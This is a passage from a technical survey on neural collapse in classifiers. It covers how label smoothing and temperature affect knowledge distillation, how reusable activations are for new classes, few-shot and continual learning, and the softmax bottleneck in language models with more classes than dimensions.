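| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Smoothed | 71.6 | 68.4 | 66.6 | 65.5 |
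| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Hard | 76.5 | 76.2 | 75.4 | 74.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Smoothed | 77.0 | 76.1 | 75.8 | 74.6 |
| Birds, MobileNetV2 | Hard | 81.1 | 81.9 | 81.3 | 75.4 |
| Birds, MobileNetV2 | Smoothed | 81.7 | 80.6 | 79.0 | 70.4 |

At T = 1 the smoothed teacher was at least as good in all three settings. Its students then got worse as the temperature rose, and the small ones lost most. (For the ResNet-18 student of the smoothed teacher, the paper's appendix gives 68.8% at T = 2 and 67.7% at T = 3, a smaller drop than in the main table.)

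Their explanation is that a smoothed teacher still gives slightly more probability to similar classes than to others. A higher temperature magnifies this difference, so the student's activations for standard poodles drift towards those for miniature poodles. This undoes the separation that Shen and colleagues saw as the benefit of smoothing. Template-plane plots of the students show the drift.

To measure it, they computed a diffusion index for ten ImageNet classes. For each class, they took the squared distances from its mean activation to the means of 4 similar and 20 dissimilar classes, and divided each by the sum of all 24. The index is the average percentage change in these relative distances when the distillation temperature T goes from 1 to 3, calculated separately for similar and dissimilar classes. On training images, the index for Labrador retrievers in the ResNet-18 student was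 −2.8% for similar classes and +0.5% for dissimilar ones, and all ten classes moved in the predicted direction in both students.

The drift is small and may not have caused the lost accuracy. On training images, the relative distance to similar classes, averaged over the ten classes, fell by 1.5% in the ResNet-18 student and 1.7% in the ResNet-50 student, yet the ResNet-18 student lost 5.0 points of accuracy and the ResNet-50 student only 1.2. On validation images the distance fell by 3.0% and 0.8%, which fits the accuracy losses better. But a student that confuses similar breeds more often will also have class means that are closer together, so the drift could be a result of the errors.

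Very small probabilities don't stay negligible at higher temperatures when a dataset has hundreds of classes, though their account assumes they do. A probability 100 times smaller than another at T = 1 is only 10 times smaller at T = 2 and 4.6 times smaller at T = 3, and hundreds of such classes together hold most of the target's probability. Small students may therefore perform worse partly because the loss makes them match hundreds of nearly equal logits.

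The softness of the targets isn't the only thing that affects the student's accuracy. On bird images, the outputs of a teacher trained with label smoothing have the same entropy at temperature T = 1 as those of a teacher trained on hard targets at about T = 1.48, but a ResNet-50 student reached 83.7% accuracy with the first and 82.6% with the second.

### Which disagreements come from the setup

Temperature can explain the result on handwritten digits, because Müller and colleagues matched logits by squared error there, which is like using a high temperature. It doesn't explain their CIFAR-10 result, where the smoothed teachers ran at T = 1. The difference there is that they tried the hard-target teachers at several temperatures, whereas Shen and colleagues fixed T = 1 for both kinds of teacher. Fixing T = 1 puts a hard-target teacher at a disadvantage, because one that fits its training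 images almost perfectly gives nearly hard labels at that temperature. In the MobileNetV2 rows above, the smoothed teacher gives the better student at T = 1, but the best student of all comes from the hard-target teacher at T = 2, with a lead of less than 0.2 points.

How far the teacher has collapsed depends on the dataset. Networks usually fit CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, but an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet is far from collapse even with label smoothing, so a student can learn more from its outputs.

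The weight on the true label seems to matter less than the size of the student. When Shen and colleagues gave the true labels a weight of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 on ImageNet, the student trained by the smoothed teacher beat the one trained by the unsmoothed teacher by 0.15 to 0.26 points. At a temperature of 3, the ResNet-50 student did slightly better with the smoothed teacher, while the ResNet-18 student did 3 points worse.

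The teacher's accuracy also matters. On iNaturalist 2019, a dataset of species with unequal class sizes, smoothing lowered a ResNet-50 teacher's accuracy by 0.8 points, and its students lost 0.5 and 1.3 points. Results can also differ between laboratories by more than the effect being studied. Shen and colleagues got 78.4% from a smoothed teacher, while Chandrasegaran and colleagues got 80.9% with the same teacher and student designs, bird dataset and T = 1.

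### What work since 2025 adds

A student can gain accuracy from soft targets without learning much from its teacher. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) compared distillation with label smoothing and with a control that replaced the teacher's outputs with equal probabilities for all classes. Both matched or beat distillation on accuracy, but neither made the student resemble the teacher, particularly in its mistakes. So when a distilled student is more accurate than one trained on hard targets, this is not evidence that the teacher's small probabilities helped.

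The teacher's output probabilities can carry much more information than class labels. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), a teacher memorised random labels from 20 classes, so the only pattern to learn was the teacher's own. A student trained on 60% of the points with the teacher's outputs at temperature T = 20 got about 66% of the remaining labels right. With class labels alone it got about 6%, close to chance. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), higher temperatures helped most when training data were scarce, and using only the teacher's top class removed much of the gain.

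The advice to use T = 1 with a smoothed teacher has an exception. In *A Unified Revisit of Temperature in Classification-Based Knowledge Distillation*, Frank and Davis (2026) briefly fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained teachers on a new dataset with label smoothing of α = 0.1. They trained the students for 512 or 1,024 passes, compared with 200 in Chandrasegaran and colleagues' work. Temperatures of 10 or more often worked best. For example, a small MobileViTv2 student on CIFAR-100 reached 82.3% accuracy at T = 1 and 83.9% at T = 10.

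Fine-tuning the teacher for longer made the students worse and removed the advantage of high temperatures. The teacher's top probability approached 1 while its wrong-class probabilities became closer to equal, as we would expect from a collapsing network. Teachers trained from scratch often did best at T = 1. Frank and Davis also found that high temperatures did worse on datasets whose classes, such as car models, were finer than those the teacher had first learned. They don't compare smoothed teachers with hard-target ones, so their results concern the choice of temperature, not whether to smooth.

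In *Efficient Knowledge Distillation from Model Checkpoints*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) found that a copy of the teacher network saved midway through training often taught better than the finished network, despite being much less accurate. This fits the finding that resemblance between classes peaks early in training and then fades.

Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026), in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, argue that the ideal target is the true probability of each class given the image, and that a teacher helps more the better it estimates these probabilities. They used Bayesian teachers, which average the predictions of many randomly varied copies of a network's weights. On CIFAR-100, this raised one student's accuracy from 69.4% to 73.6%, though the teacher improved by only 0.3 points. Converting a finished network into a Bayesian one without retraining raised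 the same student's accuracy by 3.2 points, even though the teacher became less accurate. Teachers trained with squared loss, which tends to produce tight collapse, gave worse students in all six pairs from the same network family, including one pair in which the teacher had gained 1.3 points.

Another option is to train the teacher with targets that keep class relations. Chhabra and colleagues found that Label Smoothing++, which uses such targets, produced the most effective teachers in their comparison. The table of class probabilities it learns can also replace the teacher, which halved training time in one experiment.

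*Consistently Informative Soft-Label Temperature for Knowledge Distillation* (2026) sets a separate temperature for each image and uses different temperatures for the teacher and the student. The ratio of the highest logit to the temperature largely determines how soft the target is, so one fixed temperature does not suit confident and uncertain images equally well. However, Frank and Davis found no method that consistently beat a single shared temperature.

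### Choosing a teacher and a temperature

These results suggest the following procedure.

1. Train the student directly with smoothed labels. If distillation can't beat this baseline, the teacher isn't worth its cost.
2. Check whether the teacher's outputs differ from smoothed labels. For each training image, remove the highest probability, rescale the rest to add up to 1, and divide their entropy by its maximum, log(K − 1). In the four-class example at T = 1, this gives 0.40 for the uncollapsed teacher and 1 for the collapsed one.
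3. If the only available teacher was trained from scratch with smoothing, start at T = 1 and expect higher temperatures to hurt, especially with a small student.
4. If you can train the teacher yourself, compare a hard-target teacher at temperatures from 1 to 4 with a smoothed one at T = 1. Save copies during training and try those from the middle as well.
5. If the teacher was pretrained on a broad dataset that contains your classes and then trained only briefly on yours, include T = 10 and T = 20, and train the student for a long time.

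The choice between candidates should rest on held-out images, and the best ones need repeat runs with different random starting weights, since many of the differences are below one point. The entropy check in step 2 can also mislead, because a value below 1 may mean only that the first network gives every dog image the same raised probability for "cat". The second network could learn that just as well from a fixed table of class probabilities.

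The evidence for this rule comes almost entirely from image classifiers with equal class sizes, and from students trained on the same images as their teachers. With unequal classes, smoothing may weaken the teacher before distillation begins. For translation, Chandrasegaran and colleagues also found that T = 1 worked best, but it did so for teachers trained on hard targets as well as smoothed ones, so the best temperature there seems to depend on more than smoothing.

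## Reusing the activations for new classes

We can reuse a trained network for new classes by replacing its final linear layer with one fitted to those classes. For example, a network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet might then distinguish 196 car models. Tight clusters usually make this harder, because a cluster tightens as the network discards differences between images of the same class, and the new task may depend on those differences.

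### Three ways to test a layer

The linear probes that recovered hidden classes can also be trained on new classes. A nearest-neighbour classifier needs no fitting, since it gives each test image the most common label among the k training images with the closest activations. Fine-tuning replaces the final linear layer and continues training every layer on the new classes.

Like clustering, nearest-neighbour classification is a stricter test than a probe, because a small difference between two car models has little effect on the distance between activations when the backgrounds differ a lot. Fine-tuning can add information that the frozen activations lacked, so it tests how good a starting point the network is, not how much information its last hidden layer already contains.

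The penalty on the probe's weights needs to be tuned for each network. A network with short activations needs large weights, so a fixed penalty would put it at a disadvantage. Kornblith and colleagues tried 45 penalty strengths between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁵, chose one using held-out images, and then refitted the probe on all the training images.

### Nine losses and eight datasets

The same study trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine losses. Apart from cross-entropy with hard and smoothed targets, these were:

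- sigmoid cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no decision
- dropout on the last hidden layer
- extra weight decay on the final linear layer
- a penalty on the squared length of the logit vector
- logit normalisation, which scales the logit vector to a fixed length
- cosine softmax, which replaces the dot products with cosines divided by a temperature
- squared error

The eight new tasks were to classify photographs of dishes, bird species, scenes, car models, pet breeds and flowers, and the images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table orders the losses by R², the measure of class separation, computed on the ImageNet training images. The other columns give accuracy in percent, and the last is the average over the eight tasks.

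| Loss | R² | ImageNet | Cars, probe | Cars, nearest neighbours | Pets, probe | Fine-tuned average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard targets | 0.349 | 77.0 | 60.3 | 28.9 | 92.0 | 86.2 |
| Smoothed targets | 0.420 | 77.6 | 54.8 | 27.3 | 92.9 | 86.3 |
| Sigmoid | 0.427 | 77.9 | 56.1 | 26.7 | 92.5 | 86.3 |
| Dropout | 0.461 | 77.5 | 54.7 | 27.8 | 92.6 | 86.4 |
| Logit normalisation | 0.517 | 77.8 | 45.4 | 24.1 | 92.0 | 85.2 |
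| Extra weight decay | 0.572 | 77.7 | 50.3 | 24.4 | 92.4 | 86.4 |
| Logit penalty | 0.601 | 77.7 | 48.3 | 22.4 | 92.3 | 86.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 0.641 | 77.9 | 36.7 | 19.0 | 91.1 | 85.1 |
| Squared error | 0.845 | 77.2 | 15.3 | 9.1 | 84.7 | 85.6 |

Hard targets gave the lowest ImageNet accuracy and the most reusable activations. Averaged over the eight tasks, probe accuracy fell from about 76% with hard targets to about 48% with squared error. The rank correlation between R² and average probe accuracy was −0.93. It was still −0.90 without squared error, so the result doesn't depend on the most extreme loss.

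The pattern held for Inception v3, a network of a different design, where probe accuracy on cars was 64.4% with hard targets, 60.3% with smoothed targets and 18.8% with squared error. It also held on a test set of 22,431 chest X-rays, which look very different from ImageNet photographs. Hard targets gave the best probes for four of the five conditions and tied for the best on the fifth.

### The temperature sweep

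The nine losses differ in more than how tightly they pack the clusters, so the correlation alone doesn't show that tightness is the cause. Kornblith and colleagues therefore varied only the temperature of cosine softmax.

| Temperature | R² | ImageNet | Cars, probe | Flowers, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.236 | 74.9 | 62.9 | 93.6 |
| 0.02 | 0.358 | 77.0 | 58.5 | 91.2 |
| 0.04 | 0.562 | 77.6 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
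| 0.06 | 0.693 | 77.5 | 33.3 | 72.7 |
| 0.08 | 0.770 | 77.6 | 25.7 | 63.2 |

A low temperature, like a large scaling factor (such as the 64 described earlier), makes the loss small while the clusters are still loose.

Going from 0.04 to 0.08 hardly changed ImageNet accuracy but lowered probe accuracy on cars by 19 points, so ImageNet accuracy doesn't reveal the damage. This is the strongest evidence that tightness itself, or something that changes closely with it, makes activations less reusable.

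### Why fine-tuning closes the gap

On cars, the probe was 45 points worse with squared error than with hard targets, but after fine-tuning the two networks scored 91.4% and 91.3%. Averaged over the eight tasks, the best loss beat hard targets by 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Cosine softmax and logit normalisation were about a point behind, mostly because of the scene dataset.

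Kornblith and colleagues compared the layers of 18 networks, two for each loss, using centred kernel alignment. This method computes how similar each pair of images is in a layer of each network, then measures how well the similarities match between networks. The early and middle layers were much alike, and consistent differences appeared only in the last third, from about the 13th of the 16 blocks. In the last hidden layer, 92.8% of the activations were non-zero with hard targets, against less than 25% with logit normalisation, cosine softmax or squared error.

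Fine-tuning changes these late layers substantially anyway, so it overwrites most of what the loss did to them.

### When the new classes are old ones

In the first table, smoothed targets did slightly better than hard ones only on pets. Of the 37 breeds, 25 are also ImageNet classes. Kornblith and colleagues got 71.2% accuracy on pets without training a probe, by mapping each ImageNet class to a breed. The same method gave 4.0% on cars, where none of the 196 classes matches an ImageNet class.

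They also relearned the ImageNet classes, replacing each network's final linear layer with one fitted to 40,000 validation images and testing it on 10,000 others. Hard-target networks now did worst, and networks with higher R² did much better. Tight clusters help when the new layer has to separate the same classes the network was trained on.

Tight clusters hurt accuracy on new classes, but they didn't hurt it on unusual pictures of familiar classes. On sketches of ImageNet objects, training with hard targets gave 21.8% accuracy, while cosine softmax, which separates the classes more, gave 24.8%.

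### Few examples per class

Galanti and colleagues argue that collapse explains why networks trained on many classes can learn new ones from a few examples. They treat classes as random draws from one large population and prove that V, their variance measure for pairs of classes, is on average about as small for new classes as for the training classes. The gap between the two averages shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of training classes, provided the network keeps the class means apart.

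They then bound the error of a classifier that picks the nearest class mean, with the means estimated from n examples of each of k new classes:

error ≤ 16(k − 1) · V · (1 + 1/n)

With five classes and five examples each, the right-hand side is about 77V, so the bound is informative only if V is below 0.013. Stronger assumptions about the shape of the clusters give much tighter bounds.

They trained networks on between 5 and 60 classes, froze them, and fitted a linear classifier to five new classes at a time. With more training classes, the clusters of the training classes became looser, those of the new classes became tighter, and accuracy on the new classes rose. This mostly resolves the conflict with the nine-loss study, which measured R² on the training classes. Few-shot learning works better when the new classes form tight clusters, and tight clusters of training classes don't guarantee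 that.

One of their results even agrees with the nine-loss study. To avoid overfitting to the training classes, they selected a network from the first 60 passes through the data instead of averaging over passes 90 to 100. On Mini-ImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet, this raised accuracy with five examples per class from 72.4% to 74.7%.

New clusters can be looser when there are more examples from which to estimate their means. Suppose two new classes have means 6 units apart in 512 dimensions, and each class varies with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension. V is then about 14, far from collapse. A classifier that knows the exact means would still misclassify only 0.1% of inputs, because only the variation along the line between the means matters. If it estimates the means from five examples per class, noise in the other 511 directions tilts the estimated line, and the error rises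 to about 13%.

For networks trained without labels, which rarely collapse in every direction, *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) argues that good few-shot performance requires tight clusters only along the directions that distinguish the classes. The example above supports this when the means are accurate. With very few examples, spread in the other directions also reduces accuracy.

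### Which new classes form good clusters

Some new classes fit a trained network better than others, but the theory of Galanti and colleagues treats them as interchangeable. The unconstrained features model can't explain the difference, because it leaves out the inputs. *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead analyses a two-layer network after a single step of gradient descent on squared error.

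With two training classes, that step makes the network sensitive to one direction in input space, the difference between the classes' average inputs. The further a new class's average input lies from zero along this direction, the more compact its cluster. Two new classes separate well if their averages lie far out on opposite sides of zero, and badly if they lie far out on the same side. If a new class's average lies near zero, training adds almost nothing, and its activations are about as useful as those of a random network.

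If the training classes are dogs and trucks, cats and buses should form compact, separate clusters. Cats and foxes should also form compact clusters, but these would overlap because the network treats both as dog-like. This may also explain the poor results on cars, since ImageNet has only a few broad car classes, such as sports car and convertible, each covering many models.

The theory covers only one training step, but experiments with fully trained ResNets are consistent with it. Yoo and colleagues trained on cars, birds, products or clothing, then checked how often a test image's nearest neighbour had the same class. Training on the matching domain gave the best result in 29 of 32 comparisons. Adding all the ImageNet classes to the training set did not clearly help more than adding only the related ones. Removing some of the new classes that the network had assigned to the same training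 class as other new classes improved the nearest-neighbour score by 2.3 points more than removing the same number at random, although in some runs random removal did better.

### R² can mislead

MaxSup, the variant of label smoothing that penalises the highest logit, is an exception to the relationship between R² and how well activations can be reused for new classes. Zhou and colleagues fitted linear probes for CIFAR-10 to ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet.

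| Loss | R² | Within-class distance | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard targets | 0.403 | 0.311 | 81.4% |
| Smoothed targets | 0.469 | 0.263 | 74.6% |
| MaxSup | 0.519 | 0.293 | 81.0% |
| Logit penalty | 0.645 | 0.284 | 72.4% |

MaxSup gave a much better probe than smoothing, even though its R² was higher. The higher R² comes from classes that are further apart, and moving classes apart, unlike shrinking the clusters, doesn't discard information about single images. Within-class distance doesn't fully predict the results either, since the logit penalty left a larger within-class distance than smoothing did and still gave the worst probe.

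The size of these gaps also depends on the probe. In the nine-loss study, smoothing lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.8 points, and the hard-target probe reached 92.4%. The scores here are lower, probably because the probe was less thoroughly tuned, and this may exaggerate the differences between losses.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier may receive images that belong to none of its classes, and should ideally recognise them as unfamiliar. Tight clusters help because they leave more empty space between the familiar classes. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared the layers of a VGG17 network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The more collapsed layers were better at detecting unfamiliar images but less useful for training probes on new classes.

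They therefore split the network into an encoder, which contains most of the layers, and a projector. An extra loss on the encoder pushes each activation away from its nearest neighbour in the batch, which keeps the clusters loose. The projector has two layers with frozen weights in the shape of a regular simplex, and it tightens the clusters again before the final linear layer.

They detected unfamiliar images with the energy score, log(e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K)), which tends to be higher for familiar images. They set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and measured the share of unfamiliar images that it also accepted. The table gives averages over eight other datasets, and lower is better in both error columns.

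| VGG17 layer | Within-class variation | Probe error on new classes | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.766 | 49.5% | 94.9% |
| Split network, encoder | 2.175 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| Split network, projector | 0.393 | 66.4% | 65.1% |

Each part of the split network did better than the ordinary network at the task it was designed for, but the split network was 0.4 points less accurate on the original classes. Detection was still poor, since the projector missed almost two thirds of the unfamiliar images.

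The gain on new classes may depend less on collapse than the split design suggests. Harun and colleagues also replaced batch normalisation in the encoder with group normalisation, which doesn't depend on the other images in the batch. With batch normalisation, the split network's probe error was 52.0%, worse than the ordinary network's. For a small image transformer, probe error was 52.6% with the split design and 52.7% without it.

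### Learning classes one group after another

In continual learning, a network trains on a sequence of tasks and usually loses accuracy on the earlier ones. A common remedy is to store some old examples in a replay buffer and mix them into later training. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, measured the drop in accuracy both in the network's own predictions and in a linear probe fitted to the frozen activations of the old task.

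One study split CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and a dataset of bird species into ten tasks each. A small buffer of old examples was enough to keep the old classes linearly separable, but the network's own predictions recovered only with a much larger buffer. The gap between separability and the network's accuracy closed only when the buffer held nearly all the old data. This gap was much smaller when each task had its own final linear layer. Pretrained networks lost almost no separability, even with tiny buffers.

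When training moved to a new task without replay, the means of the old classes soon had almost no component in the directions spanned by the current class means, just like the means of classes the network had never seen. The remaining information about the old classes lay in the other directions, where the theory predicts that weight decay shrinks it by a factor of 1 − (learning rate × weight decay) per step. With the learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0001 that Lanzillotta and colleagues used for a ResNet on CIFAR-100, halving it would take about 69,000 steps, or more than four tasks of 200 passes each, so weight decay alone erases the old classes slowly.

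With a small buffer, the final linear layer fails for a different reason. The few stored examples of a class collapse almost to a point, while the class's other images remain spread out. Many final layers classify the stored examples perfectly, but most of their boundaries cut through the real clusters. The means of the stored examples also lie too far from the centre. Lanzillotta and colleagues confirmed both effects by building classifiers from class means and covariances. Replacing either the true means or the true covariances with estimates from the buffer lowered accuracy.

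A good probe result is of limited use because fitting the probe requires the old task's data, which may no longer be available after deployment. Refitting the final layer on the buffer alone would repeat the original problem.

### Choosing a layer

If there is enough data and computing time to fine-tune, the pretraining loss hardly matters, and it makes sense to choose the network by other criteria.

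If the network must stay frozen and the new classes are really new, the safest choice is to train it with hard targets for an ordinary length of time. Squared error and high-temperature cosine losses are the worst choices. The loss changes the last hidden layer most, so it is worth fitting a second probe a few blocks earlier and choosing between the two on held-out images. In a ResNet-50, the output of the 12th block is a reasonable candidate.

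Tight clusters help when the new classes overlap the old ones, when the task is to recognise the old classes in unusual images, and when the network must reject unfamiliar inputs. A system that must both reject unfamiliar inputs and recognise new classes can use activations from a different layer for each task.

For few-shot learning, we should measure V on examples of the new classes and not rely on R² for the old ones. Small samples make V much too low, because noise in the estimated means makes the classes look further apart. In the 512-dimensional example, five examples per class would give a V of about 1.7 instead of 14. We can correct this by dividing each class's sum of squared deviations by n − 1 instead of n, and subtracting the two variances, each divided by n, from the squared distance between the means.

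## Handling more classes than dimensions, as in language models

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, the words and pieces of words in its vocabulary. At each step it predicts the next token. Its final linear layer works like that of an image network, but it usually has far more classes than dimensions. Müller and colleagues pointed this out for a translation model with about 30,000 tokens and 512 dimensions. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists vocabulary sizes of around 50,000 for GPT-2 and 128,000 for Llama 3.1. A regular simplex with one vertex per token doesn't fit into the last hidden layer, so the clusters need another arrangement. The final layer also can't produce every combination of token probabilities.

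### Why the simplex runs out of room

In a regular simplex, the cosine between any two of the K templates is −1/(K − 1). Suppose the templates have length 1 and some weighted sum of them, a_1w_1 + … + a_Kw_K, equals zero. Let A be the sum of the weights. Taking the dot product with any template w_j gives

a_j − (A − a_j)/(K − 1) = 0

so a_j = A/K for every j. All the weights must be equal, so any K − 1 of the templates are linearly independent and need K − 1 dimensions. A d-dimensional space therefore holds a regular simplex of at most d + 1 templates.

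With more than d + 1 templates in d dimensions, some pair always has a cosine of at least 0, which means the two are at most 90 degrees apart. Alcala and colleagues take this bound from Rankin's work on packing points on a sphere. Every pair can still be at least 90 degrees apart up to K = 2d templates, but beyond that some pair must be closer.

When d is large, class directions can stay well separated even if there are more classes than dimensions. If we draw 30,000 directions at random in 512 dimensions, a typical pair has a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, and the closest pair has a cosine of about 0.25, an angle of 75 degrees.

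### The arrangements that theory predicts

Jiang, Qu and colleagues work out what replaces the simplex (*Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, 2023). They use the unconstrained features model with the same scaling as NormFace (vectors of length 1, no biases, and a temperature). The margin is the gap between the correct score and the highest wrong score, before dividing by the temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, the smallest margin in the training set dominates the loss, so the best arrangement makes that margin as large as possible.

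For given templates, the largest margin an activation of class k can have is the distance from w_k to the convex hull of the other templates, the smallest convex shape that contains them. The activation with this margin points from the nearest point of the hull towards w_k. The templates should therefore maximise the smallest of these distances over all classes. Jiang and colleagues call such an arrangement a softmax code.

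| Number of classes | Best arrangement | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Up to d + 1 | Regular simplex | K/(K − 1) |
| d + 2 to 2d | For example, templates along the coordinate axes, in both directions | 1 |
| More than 2d, in a plane | Regular polygon | 1 − cos(360°/K) |
| More than 2d, in more dimensions | No general formula | Below 1 |

In 512 dimensions, the margin is 1.002 for 513 classes and still 1 for 1,024 classes, whereas in a plane it is only 0.002 for 100 classes. For 30,000 classes in 512 dimensions, the random directions above already give a margin of about 0.75 if each activation points the same way as its template. At a temperature of 1/30, a value used in face recognition, the correct class's logit then leads the nearest wrong one by about 22. Even if all 29,999 wrong classes were that close, the loss would be only about 0.000005.

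Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction by training a ResNet-18 with a 10-dimensional last hidden layer on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. At low temperatures, the activations gathered at their class means, the templates lined up with those means, and the margin approached its theoretical maximum. When they reduced d in a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy fell slowly, much like the largest possible margin.

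These results depend on the fixed lengths. Jiang and colleagues found that when networks were trained with ordinary weight decay instead and had many classes, their templates did not have equal length and spacing. Most language models are trained without fixing the lengths of their templates.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* that, under certain conditions, as weight decay shrinks to zero, gradient descent leads to templates of equal length whose closest pair is as far apart as possible. Jiang and colleagues conjecture that this is the same arrangement as a softmax code, and prove it for d = 2 and for K ≤ d + 1.

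Gao and colleagues call their arrangement a Grassmannian frame, which can mislead because their theorem uses signed cosines. The usual definition minimises the largest absolute cosine between any two vectors, so opposite vectors count as badly as identical ones. For four templates in a plane, the usual definition gives angles of 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, whereas the theorem gives a square, which has a margin of 1.

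### Slightly more classes than dimensions

For K between d + 2 and 2d, Alcala and colleagues proved that the softmax codes are exactly the arrangements in which every two templates are at least 90 degrees apart. There are many of these, and they don't all have the same cross-entropy loss at temperatures above zero. If the activations equal their templates, the arrangements with the lowest loss consist of K − d regular simplices at right angles to one another.

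With six classes in four dimensions, for example, the two candidates are a tetrahedron plus a pair of opposite vectors, and two triangles in perpendicular planes. By the formula in the paper, the tetrahedron and pair have the lower loss below a temperature of about 0.5, and the triangles do above it. The difference is small: at a temperature of 0.2, the average loss is 0.0203 for the tetrahedron and pair and 0.0211 for the triangles, so training may well end in either arrangement.

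The image network ViT-B/16, with 1,000 classes and 768 dimensions, falls in this range. At a low temperature, the theory says its templates would form one simplex of 538 classes and 231 opposite pairs. The theory assumes vectors of length 1 and no biases, so an ordinary ViT may look different. Alcala and colleagues leave open the case K > 2d, which includes language models.

### Similar classes can now sit closer together

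In a regular simplex, all positions are equivalent, so it doesn't matter which class gets which. In most other arrangements, some positions are closer together than others. Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with a two-dimensional last hidden layer on automobiles, cats, dogs and trucks. The best arrangement is a square, which leaves three ways to assign the classes. In all five training runs, cats and dogs ended up as neighbours.

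They then fixed the templates in each of the three assignments before training. Test accuracy was 89.95% with cats and dogs on opposite corners, and 91.90% and 92.13% with the other two assignments. All three are equally good under the unconstrained features model, so the preference must come from the inputs and the network. Gao and colleagues also found that networks with the same arrangement of templates generalised very differently when the classes were assigned to different positions. So with more classes than dimensions, a network can reach the lowest possible loss and still place similar classes near each other, which is impossible in an exact simplex.

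Fixing the templates in advance is therefore riskier than it is with a simplex. Jiang and colleagues suggest setting each template to a running average of its class's activations. On CIFAR-100 this worked about as well as learning the templates, and it removed 31% of the parameters of a face-recognition network.

### What a narrow final layer rules out

The logits for many inputs form a matrix with one row per input and one column per class. This matrix is the product of the activations and the templates, so its rank is at most d. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) compares it with the matrix of true log-probabilities of the next token. Adding a separate constant to each row of logits leaves the probabilities unchanged and changes the rank by at most 1. If the rank of the true matrix exceeds d + 1, the network must therefore get the probabilities wrong for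 at least one context, however powerful its earlier layers are.

A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens has 29,999 independent logit differences, but a 512-dimensional hidden vector can control only 512 of them. The templates and biases then determine the rest.

The effect is visible in two dimensions with four classes, no biases and the templates (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87) and (0.1, 0). The fourth template is a weighted average of the others:

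w_4 = 0.4w_1 + 0.3w_2 + 0.3w_3

Every logit is a dot product with h, so z_4 is the same weighted average of z_1, z_2 and z_3. In terms of probabilities,

p_4 = p_1^0.4 · p_2^0.3 · p_3^0.3

This relation holds for every h. Suppose that class 1 and class 4 each follow a certain context half of the time. The network can't give both a probability of 0.5, because p_2 and p_3 would then have to be zero, which would make p_4 zero too. Its lowest possible loss is 1.05, with probabilities of 0.62 for class 1 and 0.20 for class 4, compared with 0.69 if it could give both 0.5.

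Yang and colleagues' remedy is a mixture of softmaxes. The network computes several activation vectors for each context, applies softmax to each, and averages the resulting probabilities. The logarithm of an average of softmaxes has no such limit on its rank. On Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, this lowered test perplexity (e raised to the average loss per token) from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. Yang and colleagues can't measure the rank of the true matrix because nobody knows the true probabilities, so the evidence that it is high is indirect.

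### Classes that can never come first

A weighted average can't exceed the largest of the numbers it averages. In the example, z_4 is therefore never the highest logit.

| Activation h | p_1 | p_2 | p_3 | p_4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0.969 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.026 |
| (−4, 0) | 0.001 | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.043 |
| (0.1, 0), the template of class 4 | 0.275 | 0.237 | 0.237 | 0.251 |
| (0.19, 0), the best case for class 4 | 0.299 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.252 |

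Even when h equals the template of class 4, the classifier predicts class 1, because class 1's template points in the same direction and is ten times as long. The probability of class 4 never exceeds 0.252.

*Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) proves in general that if a template lies inside the convex hull of the others and there are no biases, some other class always has a higher logit. This can't happen when all the templates have the same length, because no point on a sphere lies inside the hull of other points on it. A template inside the hull must be shorter than at least one of the others, and Demeter and colleagues note that rare words often have short templates.

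A large enough bias can make such a class the most probable one. A bias of b multiplies the class's odds by e^b, so a bias of 3.3 on class 4 would let its probability reach 0.9 for activations near the origin. Demeter and colleagues found much smaller biases in one of their models, −0.13 on average for the words inside the hull.

*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) considers the ranking of all the classes, not only which one comes first. Four classes can be ranked in 24 ways, but only 12 of those rankings are reachable with two dimensions and no biases. The templates determine which 12, and in the example none of the 12 puts class 4 first.

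### How often this happens in practice

Demeter and colleagues trained small recurrent language models with 50, 100 and 200 dimensions on Wikipedia text. In one type of model, their method classified 6,155 words as inside the hull with 50 dimensions and 2,064 with 200. In the other type, a mixture of softmaxes, they took the 500 most favoured words inside the hull and averaged the highest probability that each one reached. This average rose from 0.4% to 40% as the model widened.

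A word inside the hull can't have a probability above 50%, since another word is always at least as probable. An average of 40% therefore suggests that the approximate method included some words outside the hull. In a 100-dimensional model, mixing in simple counts of three-word sequences cut the perplexity on these words from 646 to 307, but lowered overall perplexity only from 67.4 to 67.0.

Grivas and colleagues built an exact test that includes the biases. For a token t, it searches for an activation that satisfies

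(w_j − w_t)·h + b_j − b_t < 0 for every other token j

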